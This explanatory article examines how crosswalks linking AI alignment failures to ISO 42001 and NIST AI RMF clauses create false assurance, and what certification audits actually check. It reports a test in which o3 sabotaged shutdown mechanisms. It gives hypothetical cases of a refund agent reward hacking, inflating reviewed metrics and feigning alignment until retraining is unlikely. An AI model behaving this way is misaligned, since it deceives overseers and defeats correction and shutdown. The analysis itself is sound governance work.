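# False assurance from mapping AI alignment risks to management-system controls

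## Crosswalks, management systems and alignment failures

A crosswalk is a table that pairs items in one framework with related items in another. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) keep crosswalks because several standards, laws and guidelines on AI risk now apply to them at once. Some crosswalks, and some looser lists in articles and sales material, pair alignment failures (an AI model pursuing something its developers never intended) with clauses of a management-system standard. This kind of standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk, acts, checks and improves, not the products it makes. The pairing alone does not show that anyone has dealt with the failure, though a reader can easily assume it does.

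A typical example is Speeki's *The loss of control problem*, an undated article for executives about what happens when AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, "go off-script". Speeki describes agents that act faster than any supervisor can follow, agents that disable their oversight mechanisms, and goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its instructions as it interacts with users and its surroundings. The company cites a test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 runs. Near the end, Speeki presents ISO 42001 as the remedy, writing that it "provides the management system framework through which these risks can be governed". The references below the last paragraph include Clauses 6.1, 8, 9 and 10 of the standard, which cover planning for risk, operations, performance evaluation and improvement.

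Speeki earns money from ISO 42001. In Speeki's *Changing the World*, its chief executive, Scott Lane, calls it an "ESG and sustainability assurance firm" (environmental, social and governance), and the group includes a certification body in France, which audits organisations against a standard and issues certificates. Speeki's sales page for ISO 42001, *AI is already shaping business decisions. Now it needs governance*, offers the certification audit, training and record-keeping software. Speeki states on that page that no firm in the group does consulting, so it should not end up auditing its own advice. Speeki's *Setting the standard, not just meeting it* lists accreditations (outside confirmations that a certifier is competent) only for ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard. The company may hold one for ISO 42001 that the page leaves out.

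None of this makes the article wrong. Speeki tells executives to verify, rather than assume, that their agents stay within bounds. Its *Mapping your AI risk landscape* warns against treating risk mapping as a box-ticking exercise. The loss-of-control article does not promise that a certified company's agents will accept being shut down. But it opens with a frightening list of failures and ends with a list of clause numbers, and an executive who skims it has to work out alone how the two relate.

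### Why organisations map one framework to another

Crosswalks are useful in practice because they help companies avoid doing the same work several times under different names. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out the questions people use mappings to answer in cybersecurity, where the practice is older: how conforming to one standard helps with another, which parts of the second standard the first misses, and which other requirements a company has satisfied by carrying out one assessment.

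*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) gives the example of a lender with a credit-scoring model. The lender may want an ISO 42001 certificate, follow American guidance for internal risk work, and have duties under the European Union's AI Act. The same model documentation, bias tests and decision logs can serve all three purposes, provided someone has worked out which document meets which requirement.

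*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) estimates the saving for AI in transport networks, where carmakers, roadside operators and cloud providers each hold part of the evidence. It consolidates 154 obligations from the same three sources (55 from ISO 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the American framework) into 12 controls, which are measures an organisation adopts to treat risks. Twenty shared documents support all 12. In deployments that span vehicle, roadside and cloud, this cut the evidence a company would have to produce by 45.9% compared with keeping a separate file for each framework. The figures come from software that runs the catalogue against four deployment scenarios, not from companies that tried it, and the paper states that the results do not establish readiness to comply. Even so, consolidation almost certainly reduces the work, because a company can write one incident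 procedure instead of three if all three frameworks require one.

That argument is entirely about effort and documentation, so it would hold just as well if none of the 12 controls affected a model's behaviour.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, hosts on its website a two-column crosswalk between the American framework and ISO 42001. The left column lists framework items such as Govern 2.2, under which staff and partners receive training in AI risk management. The right column lists the ISO item mapped to each, in this case "7.2 Competence". The table does not state whether the ISO item is equivalent to the framework item, contributes to it or only touches on the same subject. Scarfone and colleagues observe that many mappings share this defect and that people use the word "crosswalk" without a consistent definition.

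Readers of a crosswalk have to infer how its paired entries relate, and they reach different conclusions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, a think tank commentary on a joint US-Singapore table, describes the table as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the index page for these tables, is more cautious and warns that a listing does not imply that either resource "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". Microsoft supplied the ISO 42001 table. NIST staff review submissions for accuracy about NIST's own framework, but the conditions for listing include no equivalent check for the other document.

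### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO 42001) is a management-system standard for AI that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It shares its structure with the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, arranged as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting on the results. Annex A adds 38 reference controls under nine objectives. An organisation may exclude some of these controls, but it must record which ones it applies or excludes, and why, in a Statement of Applicability. Certification is voluntary and, as Dhiman notes, typically lasts three years with an annual surveillance audit. The feature that matters most for alignment, also identified by Dhiman, is that the standard governs the organisation's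 processes and leaves it to context, contract or law to define which risks are high or unacceptable.

ISO 42001 requires an AI system impact assessment, and the guidance items in the crosswalk that NIST hosts include assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the contrast when it describes ISO 42001 as managing risk to the organisation and the European standard being prepared for the AI Act as managing risk to people outside it. However, an impact assessment is a document the organisation writes about a system. Whether it is thorough or perfunctory, it doesn't change how the model behaves until somebody acts on it.

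NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023 as voluntary guidance, and nobody issues certificates for it. The framework has four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the context and risks of a system), Measure (testing and tracking those risks) and Manage (responding to them). These functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing a desired outcome. Some address a model's behaviour more directly than a typical management clause does. Manage 2.4, for instance, calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, covering twelve risk areas. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST is now revising version 1.0, so any crosswalk to the current numbering will need redoing.

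### Alignment failures

An *alignment failure* occurs when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend because of what it learned to pursue, rather than a lack of ability. For example, a retailer's refund agent might read a receipt correctly but reject a valid claim because refusals scored well in training. If the agent misread the receipt because it was blurry, that would be an error of ability instead.

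An alignment failure can start with the training signal. *Misspecification* is a gap between what the signal or instruction rewards and what its designers wanted. For example, the retailer wants disputes resolved, but the signal counts closed tickets. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model exploits such a gap, scoring well on the stated measure without doing the intended task, as when the agent closes tickets without answering the customer.

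A model can also fail when its training signal is faultless. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one in new situations. For example, if every customer in the training data was honest, an agent that learned to grant what the customer asks for would score the same as one that learned to grant what the policy allows. The retailer would find out which goal its agent had learned when a customer first made a fraudulent request.

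Two further terms concern what a test can reveal. In *deceptive alignment*, a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For example, the agent follows the refund policy while the retailer could still retrain it, then stops once it judges that the retailer won't. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. For instance, the agent notices that the order numbers in a trial are obviously fake and answers with unusual care. A model can have this awareness without any hidden aim, but the awareness still weakens the test because the retailer sees only how the agent acts when it knows it is being watched.

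Speeki's "goal drift" overlaps with these terms but matches none of them, because it describes change that builds up during use. The company discusses it together with concept drift, in which the world changes and a model's once-sound logic no longer fits. Concept drift is mostly a loss of accuracy, which risk managers have long experience with. According to Dhiman, Annex C of ISO 42001, a catalogue of risk sources, names "model drift". Someone who builds a crosswalk by matching words could confidently put "goal drift" and "model drift" in the same row, even though a monitor for falling accuracy may not detect an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

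### Three meanings of "covered"

A coverage claim is a statement that a framework or control deals with a named risk. People who make one may mean any of three things.

People who say that a management system covers an alignment risk may mean that a clause exists under which an organisation could handle the risk (*clause coverage*). For example, Clause 6.1 of ISO 42001 requires the organisation to assess its AI risks, and goal drift is one such risk. Claims of clause coverage are nearly always true and uninformative, because Clause 6.1 applies to any AI risk, including a newly discovered one that researchers don't know how to treat.

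They may mean that the organisation operates a control for the risk, which is *control coverage*. For example, the retailer might have a shutdown procedure with a named owner, and staff who rehearse it every quarter and file a note afterwards. These notes are process evidence, or records showing that an organisation carried out an activity.

Or they may mean *outcome coverage*, which is that the control would prevent the failure or that somebody would detect it in time to act. To show this, the retailer needs model-level evidence, meaning observations of a particular model's behaviour, training or internal workings. A rehearsal in which an engineer switches off a cooperative agent shows that the switch works and that the engineer knows where it is, but it is weak evidence about an agent that tries to keep running.

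Control coverage is useful. A company that has rehearsed a shutdown is better placed than one that has never considered it, whatever goals its agents turn out to have. But a control can be carried out exactly as specified and still mislead. Suppose the retailer's managers review the agent's ticket-closure rate every month and sign minutes of the discussion. The agent has learned to inflate that rate, so the results under review look better as the reward hacking gets worse. An auditor who asks for proof that the reviews take place will find the records in order.

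False assurance is confidence that a risk is handled when the evidence does not justify it. With crosswalks, it arises when readers mistake evidence of clause coverage or control coverage for evidence of outcome coverage. This can happen without anyone lying. Speeki's paragraph moves from clause coverage towards outcome coverage within two sentences. Speeki first describes the standard as a framework through which the risks "can be governed", which is clause coverage. It then says a "well-implemented" system "will include" a risk assessment that explicitly covers agents' behaviour, which is control coverage, and monitoring that gives "real-time visibility into agent activity", which sounds very much like a promise of detection. Yet in a companion article, *ISO 42001 as the governance foundation for agentic AI*, Speeki says an implementation "should explicitly address" limits on autonomy and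 shutdown procedures. This is Speeki's advice on how to use the standard, and a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the company followed it.

Sellers have a reason to encourage buyers to read a certificate generously. In a press release about its new ISO 42001 certificate, the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group says its certified framework lets clients "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one" (*Among the Giants*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). A certificate can reasonably replace some of a buyer's questions, such as whether the supplier has an AI policy and whether anyone is responsible for it, but it cannot replace examining how the product behaves in the buyer's own setting.

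The ambiguity also affects research figures. Butt and colleagues report 91.7% average coverage of the frameworks in scope, but their software calculates this from links in a catalogue, without observing any model. Mappings of the same standard can also disagree. Speeki maps the risk of agents escaping control to clauses of ISO 42001, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which compares its own risk categories with more than a dozen frameworks, including ISO 42001, reports that only frameworks built for agents cover its agentic AI category. They can both be right, because Speeki needed a clause broad enough to include the risk, while a search for provisions specifically about agents would be expected to produce the taxonomy's stricter result.

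Anyone judging a coverage claim therefore has to establish which meaning the evidence supports. They first need to determine what relation the author of the crosswalk row asserts between the failure and the clause. They then need to find out what the auditor examined under that clause, which may be a policy, a set of minutes or a test result. Separately, and without consulting the standard, they need to find out how the failure appears in real models, including what an observer would see and where they would have to look. They can then judge whether the auditor's evidence would have looked any different if the model had been failing.

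## How to read one row of a crosswalk

Each row of a crosswalk pairs two items that someone judged to be related, and the reader needs to know how they are related. If they are the same requirement in different words, a company that has met one has met both, but if they only share a topic, meeting one is no evidence of meeting the other.

Scarfone and colleagues call a pair with no stated relation a *concept crosswalk*. They consider it good enough for pointing readers to further material or for a first draft. They ask its author to state the table's purpose, because readers have no other basis for interpreting the pairs. For more demanding uses, they define a vocabulary of relations, which NIST applies to mappings of its cybersecurity and privacy publications.

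### Relations and rationales

Five of the relations come from set theory. The mapper treats each item as a set of its contents, such as separate requirements, and compares the two sets. In the table below, A is the left item in each row and B is the right item. The last column follows from the definitions.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | A company that has done all of B has done |
|---|---|---|
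| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more | all of A |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, but each has content the other lacks | some of A |
| Equal | A and B have the same content, perhaps in different words | all of A |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more | some of A |
| No relationship | A and B do not overlap | nothing towards A |

The mapper also gives a rationale, which is the basis for comparing the items. A *syntactic* rationale compares their wording, a *semantic* one compares their meaning, and a *functional* one compares the results of carrying them out. The choice of rationale can change the label. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has an item on managing credentials for authorised devices, users and processes, and its Privacy Framework has almost the same sentence with "individuals" in place of "users". The two items intersect on a syntactic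 rationale, because each contains a word the other lacks, but they are equal on a semantic rationale if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

The functional rationale concerns only how similar two results are, which is not the same as outcome coverage, though it sounds close. If two standards each require a monthly review of an AI system, carrying out either requirement produces a monthly review. A mapper could therefore correctly label the two requirements functionally equal even if no such review had ever caught a fault.

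Scarfone and colleagues offer a second set of labels for relating items of different kinds, such as a procedure and a desired outcome. The main label is "supports", and the mapper can add that the supporting item is an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or something that has to come first. Readers can easily read too much into "integral to". It means that nobody can achieve the other item without the supporting one, but they may also need other things.

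None of these labels means "prevents" or "detects". Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also gives no way to map the components of a technology to known threats and countermeasures, and they invite people who need this to propose a custom style. A row that pairs reward hacking with a management clause therefore implies a relationship that none of the labels describes. To use the set relations at all, the mapper would first have to restate the risk as a list of what someone handling it must do, and then compare that list with the clause.

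### ISO 42001 in the Secure Controls Framework

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a catalogue of security and AI controls. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) uses the five relations to map each part of ISO 42001, which dates from 2023 despite the title, to controls in that catalogue. Each row gives the ISO item, the rationale (functional in every row), the relation, the SCF control and a number for the strength of the relationship.

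Clause 4.4, on having an AI management system, is a "subset of" AAT-01, the SCF's general control for AI governance. If the mapper is right, a company that fully carries out AAT-01 has therefore done what Clause 4.4 requires. Meeting Clause 4.4 isn't enough to meet AAT-01, which covers more. Control A.6.2.4, on verifying and validating an AI system, "intersects with" three SCF controls, which cover general testing practices, validating the model, and assessing whether it behaves in a trustworthy way. A company that ran all three would have done part of A.6.2.4, but the table doesn't identify which part.

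The strength is 10 for Clause 4.4 and 5 for each of the testing rows. The Secure Controls Framework's guide to the method, *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, defines a scale from 1 (nominal) to 10 (strong) for comparing one control with another. The score measures how closely the two texts correspond, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the 10 beside Clause 4.4 for a rating of how well a management system restrains an AI model.

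Labels can also be doubtful. For A.6.2.8, on recording event logs, the mappers list six SCF controls, which cover development changes, service delivery, documentation, operating procedures, secure practice guidelines and product management. None of the six is about logging, and the mappers list the same six for A.6.2.7, on technical documentation. Readers cannot check this from the table, because ISO sells the text of the standard and the column for that text contains only an instruction to buy a copy.

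Most rows in the table are labelled "intersects with", which limits the table's use. Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relations for documents that are mostly alike, where few rows intersect. They also provide an automatic conversion from set relations to the "supports" labels, but they exclude "intersects with" because it shows that two items overlap but not how. The only automatic conversion they allow for such a row is to an unlabelled pair. A reader can learn something definite from the SCF's "subset of" rows, but only slightly more from its "intersects with" rows than from an unlabelled crosswalk.

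### Two rows of the NIST crosswalk

The crosswalk to ISO 42001 that NIST hosts has no labels, so a reader has to compare the items directly. The ISO column lists clauses from the final draft of the standard and items from Annex B, which gives guidance on carrying out the controls in Annex A (B.6.2.4, for instance, goes with A.6.2.4). Broadly, the items in the NIST column are outcomes, and those in the ISO column are things an organisation does.

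That difference is harmless in many rows. The outcome in Map 1.5 is that the organisation has determined and documented how much risk it will tolerate, so completing that work achieves the outcome. The difference matters when the outcome is a fact about the AI system.

Manage 2.4 is such a case. It calls for mechanisms, "in place and applied", to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes don't match its intended use, and for people who understand that this is their responsibility. Microsoft, which supplied the table, lists four ISO items beside it. Going by their titles, each could contribute something:

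- *Intended use of the AI system* (B.9.4) gives staff a baseline, since they have to know what the system is for before they can notice it straying.
- *System documentation and information for users* (B.8.2) could tell them how to stop the system and whom to call.
- *AI system technical documentation* (B.6.2.7) could describe the off switch.
- *Processes for responsible design and development* (B.6.1.3) could lead developers to build one.

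In Scarfone and colleagues' terms, the first item "precedes" the outcome and the other three may "support" it. But a company could complete all four for an agent that nobody can stop. Suppose the retailer with the refund agent has written down the agent's purpose, documented an off switch, told its staff where to find it and followed a careful design process. If the switch closes the chat window but queued refunds keep going out, the retailer has completed all four items without meeting Manage 2.4.

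AAT-15.2, a control in the Secure Controls Framework (SCF), closely follows the wording of Manage 2.4. The SCF's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2023* (2024), an earlier edition of the ISO table, gives its text: an organisation should have mechanisms to define the criteria and the responsible parties for deactivating a system. NIST asks for a mechanism that deactivates the system, while the SCF asks for one that settles when to do so and who decides. The SCF then maps AAT-15.2 to Clause 5.3, on roles, responsibilities and authorities, which a company can satisfy by assigning people to jobs. Each restatement is reasonable, but together they replace a requirement for a working shutdown mechanism with a requirement to assign responsibility. Clause 5.3 is not among Microsoft's four items, so the two mappings start from almost the same sentence but lead to entirely different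 parts of the standard.

Under Measure 2.6, the organisation should regularly evaluate the system for safety risks. The system should be "demonstrated to be safe" before deployment, its remaining risk should be within the organisation's tolerance, and it should be able to fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The safety metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and how quickly people respond to failures. The ISO items beside Measure 2.6 in the crosswalk are event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment (Clause 8.2).

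The ISO items fit the part of the NIST statement about regular evaluation well, since both describe activities. They fit the parts about the system itself much less well. Readers can test the fit by asking whether a company could complete an ISO activity and still find that the NIST statement is false. This is possible for every ISO item in this row. Event logs may contain harmful actions, monitoring may reveal that the system is hurting people, validation may end in a failed test, and a risk assessment may show that the risk exceeds the company's tolerance.

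Verification and validation come closest to the outcome. A company that sets demanding criteria, tests its system against them and deploys it only once it passes has some evidence that the system is safe. But the strength of that evidence depends on the criteria and the results, and the crosswalk doesn't include either.

A row may also contain plain mistakes. In the row for Govern 3.2, item B.3.2 has the title "Management review inputs", which belongs to Clause 9.3.2. Elsewhere in the same table, B.3.2 has the title "AI roles and responsibilities". In the row for Map 1.4, the item on AI policy appears as "Customers". In such cases, looking up the number leads to a different part of the standard than looking up the title.

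### Chains of mappings

Joining two crosswalks can produce an entirely wrong third one, even if every row in both is right. For example, someone might join a table that maps risks to NIST items with one that maps NIST items to ISO 42001 to find which ISO controls go with which risks.

Suppose a NIST item has ten elements, numbered 1 to 10. A risk, restated as a list of things somebody must do about it, shares elements 1 to 4 with the item, and an ISO control shares five elements with it. If the control's five are 1 to 5, it includes everything the risk shares with the NIST item. If they are 5 to 9, it includes none of it. Both crosswalks would look the same in either case, because one records only that the risk overlaps the NIST item and the other records only that the control does.

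In general, if the risk shares *a* of the item's *n* elements and the control shares *b*, the number they have in common within the item lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − *n*) and min(*a*, *b*).

For the numbers above, the overlap can be anything from zero to four elements. The join guarantees some overlap only when *a* + *b* is greater than *n*. For example, if the control shared seven elements instead of five, it would have to include at least one of the risk's four.

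If the control's five elements were chosen at random, they would miss all four of the risk's elements only about once in 42 times. But mappings between risks and management standards aren't random. In Measure 2.6, the ISO items match the demands for evaluation and monitoring, whereas someone worried about an alignment failure would care most about whether the system is safe and how it fails. When the control and the risk consistently match different parts of the middle item, a complete miss is much more likely than it would be by chance.

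Someone could sensibly map an agent that resists shutdown to Manage 2.4, because both concern switching a system off. Microsoft maps Manage 2.4 to user information, presumably because people need instructions. Joining the two rows would pair the agent with user information, a remedy that neither mapper proposed. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn readers about their "supports" label, telling them not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

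If one row says A is a subset of B, and another says B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. For example, one rule might require the retailer to log every refund the agent refuses, a second to log every refund decision, and a third to log every action the agent takes. A retailer that follows the third rule has followed all three. This works only if both rows use the same rationale, since a match in wording followed by a match in meaning shows little about how A relates to C.

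The direction of a relationship also matters, particularly when mappers relate many documents to one central catalogue. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026), the companion table for the AI RMF, labels Govern 1.0 a subset of AAT-01. Clause 4.4 of ISO 42001 is also a subset of AAT-01. Two subsets of the same set need not overlap, just as Lyon and Marseille are both in France but share no ground. If the label for Govern 1.0 were "equal", Clause 4.4 would have to lie inside it. AAT-01 repeats the text of Govern 1.0 almost word for word, so the NIST and ISO items probably do overlap, but a reader has to compare the texts to learn this because it can't be worked out from the labels.

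### Coverage percentages

Authors sometimes summarise a crosswalk as a percentage covered. In the table that NIST hosts, all 72 AI RMF items have at least one ISO entry, so counting rows gives 100%. Counting in the other direction also gives 100%, because all 38 Annex A controls appear in the right column through their Annex B guidance. Including the clauses gives less than 100%, because Clause 4.2, on the needs and expectations of interested parties, appears in no row. Measure 2.6 counts as covered in all of these calculations.

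A stricter count would include only the rows in which the ISO items achieve the whole NIST outcome. This table doesn't record which rows those are, so nobody can calculate that count from it.

The same overlap can produce different percentages depending on the direction of the comparison. The ISO control in the earlier example shares five elements with a NIST item of ten, so it covers 50% of the NIST item. If the control has 20 elements, the NIST item covers only 25% of the control. Both figures are correct, but either is incomplete unless the author states what it is a percentage of.

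The choice of denominator matters just as much. The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) includes entries for bare headings such as "5.0 Leadership" and labels them "no relationship". In the 2024 edition, the note beside them was "No requirements to map to". In the 2026 edition, it is "No applicable SCF control", which sounds like a gap in the catalogue. Including these headings in the denominator produces a lower coverage figure from the same table than leaving them out.

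Counting rows also gives more weight to whatever the mappers divided most finely. The last four parts of Clause 10.2, on correcting failures to meet requirements, each list the same seven SCF controls, so they take up 28 rows. Testing the AI system, through verification and validation, takes up three rows, so an average over rows would give it less than a ninth of the weight of those four parts.

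A low percentage can mislead too. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships, since including every faint connection would make a table useless. A mapper who follows this advice leaves blanks where weaker or indirect relationships exist, so a percentage calculated from the table understates the overlap.

The percentage describes only the two documents, however carefully an author chooses the direction and the denominator. The retailer's coverage would stay the same if its off switch stopped working.

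### What better labels would leave unsolved

Dhiman argues that the crosswalks now in common use imply that ISO 42001, the AI RMF and the European Union's AI Act are largely interchangeable. In his view, the three differ in three ways that no mapping can remove. This problem would remain even if every row had an accurate label.

The AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO 42001 differ in legal status and in what they govern. Only the AI Act is binding law, so Dhiman calls it a category error to treat an ISO 42001 certificate as evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the roles of the companies that supply and use them, the AI RMF addresses risk management over a system's life, and ISO 42001 addresses the organisation's management system.

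Finally, the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO 42001 rest on different ideas of risk. Under the AI Act, a system's risk category depends largely on whether its intended purpose is on a predefined list. Users of the AI RMF measure risk in context, and organisations following ISO 42001 work to keep reducing it. A credit-scoring system can therefore be high-risk in law while its measured risk is modest. Dhiman wants organisations to record each of these assessments separately, so that a favourable measurement never replaces a legal classification.

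ISO 42001 governs organisations, so a row that pairs reward hacking with one of its clauses links a particular model's behaviour to a requirement on a company. Dhiman doesn't apply his argument to alignment failures, although he says that all three frameworks only partially address increasingly agentic systems.

Dhiman nevertheless defends the use of a shared control register, a single list of an organisation's controls. Each entry links a control to its evidence and to the clause, outcome or article it serves. One document can then serve all three frameworks, as with the lender's credit-scoring model. He also expects a register to make people less likely to assume that a control satisfying one framework satisfies another.

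That benefit is less certain than the saving in work, because Dhiman has not tested the register in real organisations and leaves it to future work to compare how many gaps the register and separate programmes reveal. His summary table has the weakness he criticises. For human oversight, it lists the ISO 42001 entry as "Annex A oversight controls", without giving a control number or stating how the controls relate to human oversight, and none of the 38 controls has "oversight" in its title.

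A register is better than a two-column crosswalk because its entries link to evidence. A reader who doubts an entry can follow its link and see what evidence the organisation has. For the retailer's off switch, that might be the record of a test in which an engineer stopped the agent halfway through a batch of refunds, or the minutes of a meeting about who is allowed to stop it.

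## What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks

An auditor certifying an organisation against ISO 42001 checks that it meets the standard and does what its own documents commit it to. Those documents matter a great deal because the standard leaves most specifics to them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text of ISO 42001 as an Indian standard. In the introduction, the drafters say they avoid specific guidance on management processes, which organisations can build from other frameworks and their own experience.

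Clauses 4 to 10 broadly follow the order in which a company would set up a management system. Under Clause 4, the company works out whether it develops, supplies or uses AI, what its AI systems are for and which parts of the business the management system will cover. Under Clause 5, senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, and Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents. The company carries out its plans under Clause 8. Under Clause 9, it monitors the results, audits itself and reports to senior managers. Clause 10 requires it to correct failures and address their causes.

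### Risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability

Clause 6.1 contains most of the requirements that bear on alignment. The company first sets risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it won't. It then designs an assessment process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. In each assessment, staff identify what could stop the company from achieving its AI objectives, estimate the consequences for the company, individuals and society, and judge the likelihood where they can. They compare the results with the criteria to decide which risks to treat first.

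To treat a risk, the company decides which controls it needs, then compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't left out a necessary one. It records the result in its Statement of Applicability. A manager has to approve the treatment plan and accept any risk that remains.

Clause 6.1 also requires the impact assessment. The company assesses how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies, and considers the results in its risk assessment. Alignment failures don't fit neatly into these categories. If the retailer's refund agent rejects valid claims because refusals scored well in training, the failure is neither misuse nor intended use. A careful assessor could include it as a consequence of deployment, but the wording wouldn't prompt a less careful one to think of it.

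### Five controls in Annex A

Most controls in Annex A are one sentence long. The table below covers five that someone mapping an alignment failure is likely to choose. ISO 42001 doesn't prescribe particular records for them, so the last column lists evidence that would normally fit their wording.

| Control | What the company has to do | Evidence an auditor would normally accept |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.2, impact assessment process | Establish a process for assessing consequences for people and societies over the system's life | A written procedure and a completed, signed assessment |
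| A.6.2.2, requirements and specification | Specify and document requirements for new systems and material enhancements | An approved specification and change records |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Define and document the measures, and specify criteria for their use | A test plan, test reports and a release approval |
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Define and document what operation requires, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support | A monitoring plan, alert history and repair records |
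| A.6.2.8, event logs | Decide when to keep logs, which has to include whenever the system is in use | A logging policy, system settings and sample logs |

The auditor does not have to test the model to check any of these controls. For A.6.2.4, for example, the auditor can read the company's test reports instead.

A.6.2.4 also requires less than its title suggests. Verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. The control requires the company to define measures for both, but it doesn't require the system to pass. A.6.2.5 does, by requiring the company to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met" before deployment, but the company writes those requirements itself under A.6.2.2.

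None of the 38 controls sets a pass mark. Clause 9.1 lets the company decide what to monitor and how, as long as its methods give valid results. The retailer could require its agent to settle 95% or 70% of trial claims correctly, and it also decides who writes the trial claims. It may struggle to find an outside benchmark. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the industry group AIQI Consortium, states that no widely adopted standard fully addresses drift or consistent performance when a company retrains a model.

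Some controls go beyond paperwork. A.7.4 requires the company to ensure that the data it uses to develop and operate a system meet its quality requirements. The logs under A.6.2.8 could help someone investigate an alignment failure because they record what the agent did, but an auditor might check only that logging is switched on.

### From application to certificate

Certification bodies also work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains general rules for auditing management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditation board, reproduces requirements from both.

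The company applies by stating which activities and sites it wants certified, which processes it outsources and whether a consultant helped. The certification body reviews the application, selects auditors with suitable knowledge and calculates how much time they need.

In stage 1, the auditor mainly reviews documents. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification body's guide for its clients, lists what the auditor usually reads, including the AI policy, the Statement of Applicability, risk treatment plans and records of internal audits. The auditor also talks to senior managers about the business. The visit usually lasts two days and ends with a report on anything the company needs to fix before stage 2. At Schellman, another certification body, four to twelve weeks typically pass between the stages, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura,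 2025).

Schellman's Stage 2 audits last from three days to nine or more. The auditors assess whether the management system works in practice and, under ISO/IEC 42006, confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to interview people, observe processes and activities, and review documents and records. They may also use other methods, so they could test a model.

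LRQA also carries out "functional testing" on samples of controls, committees, risk assessment processes and complaints handling. This can come close to testing an AI system. If an auditor asked an engineer to stop the refund agent halfway through a batch of refunds, the test would show whether the off switch worked. But an auditor could also test a monthly review by confirming that the committee met and followed its agenda. LRQA's guide doesn't describe any test of how a model behaves.

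Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client that this introduces uncertainty. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly closes 2% of tickets, and an auditor reads 25 closed tickets chosen at random. The chance that all 25 were closed correctly is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The auditor would have to read 149 tickets for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was wrongly closed. They would then have to recognise the error, perhaps by comparing the customer's receipt with the refund policy. A management-system auditor is also more likely to sample minutes, approvals and test reports than tickets.

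When auditors find that the company hasn't met a requirement, they record a *nonconformity*. LRQA classes it as major if part of the management system is missing or has failed, or if the evidence raises significant doubt about whether the company can achieve its policy and objectives. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that hasn't yet had a significant effect. For example, having no AI risk assessment would probably be major, while one missed monthly review would probably be minor. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body has to verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities, and it has to accept the company's plan for the minor ones. The people who carried out the audit can't decide whether to issue the certificate.

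Auditors have to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, so an AI agent that cheats customers is not in itself a nonconformity. The auditor has to show that the company broke a rule in the standard or one of its own, for example by ignoring complaints that its procedure told staff to investigate. ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this by requiring audit teams to be competent in tracing signs of serious harm to the relevant part of the management system.

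The annual surveillance audits take about a third as long as the initial audit and often cover only a sample of the Annex A controls. Tamura gives two to five days or more, depending on how many staff are in scope. LRQA normally visits every six months. At these visits, auditors review internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes. They assess the whole system again before the three-year certificate expires.

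A model can change much faster than this. Certified companies have to tell the certification body promptly about changes that could affect whether their management system still meets the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples such as new owners, key staff, sites and major changes to processes, but it covers all kinds of management systems and doesn't mention new AI models. The retailer could replace the model behind its agent a week after a visit without changing any process. Clause 8.2 of ISO 42001 would require a new risk assessment if the change was significant, but an auditor might not see that assessment for almost a year.

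### What certification bodies have to show

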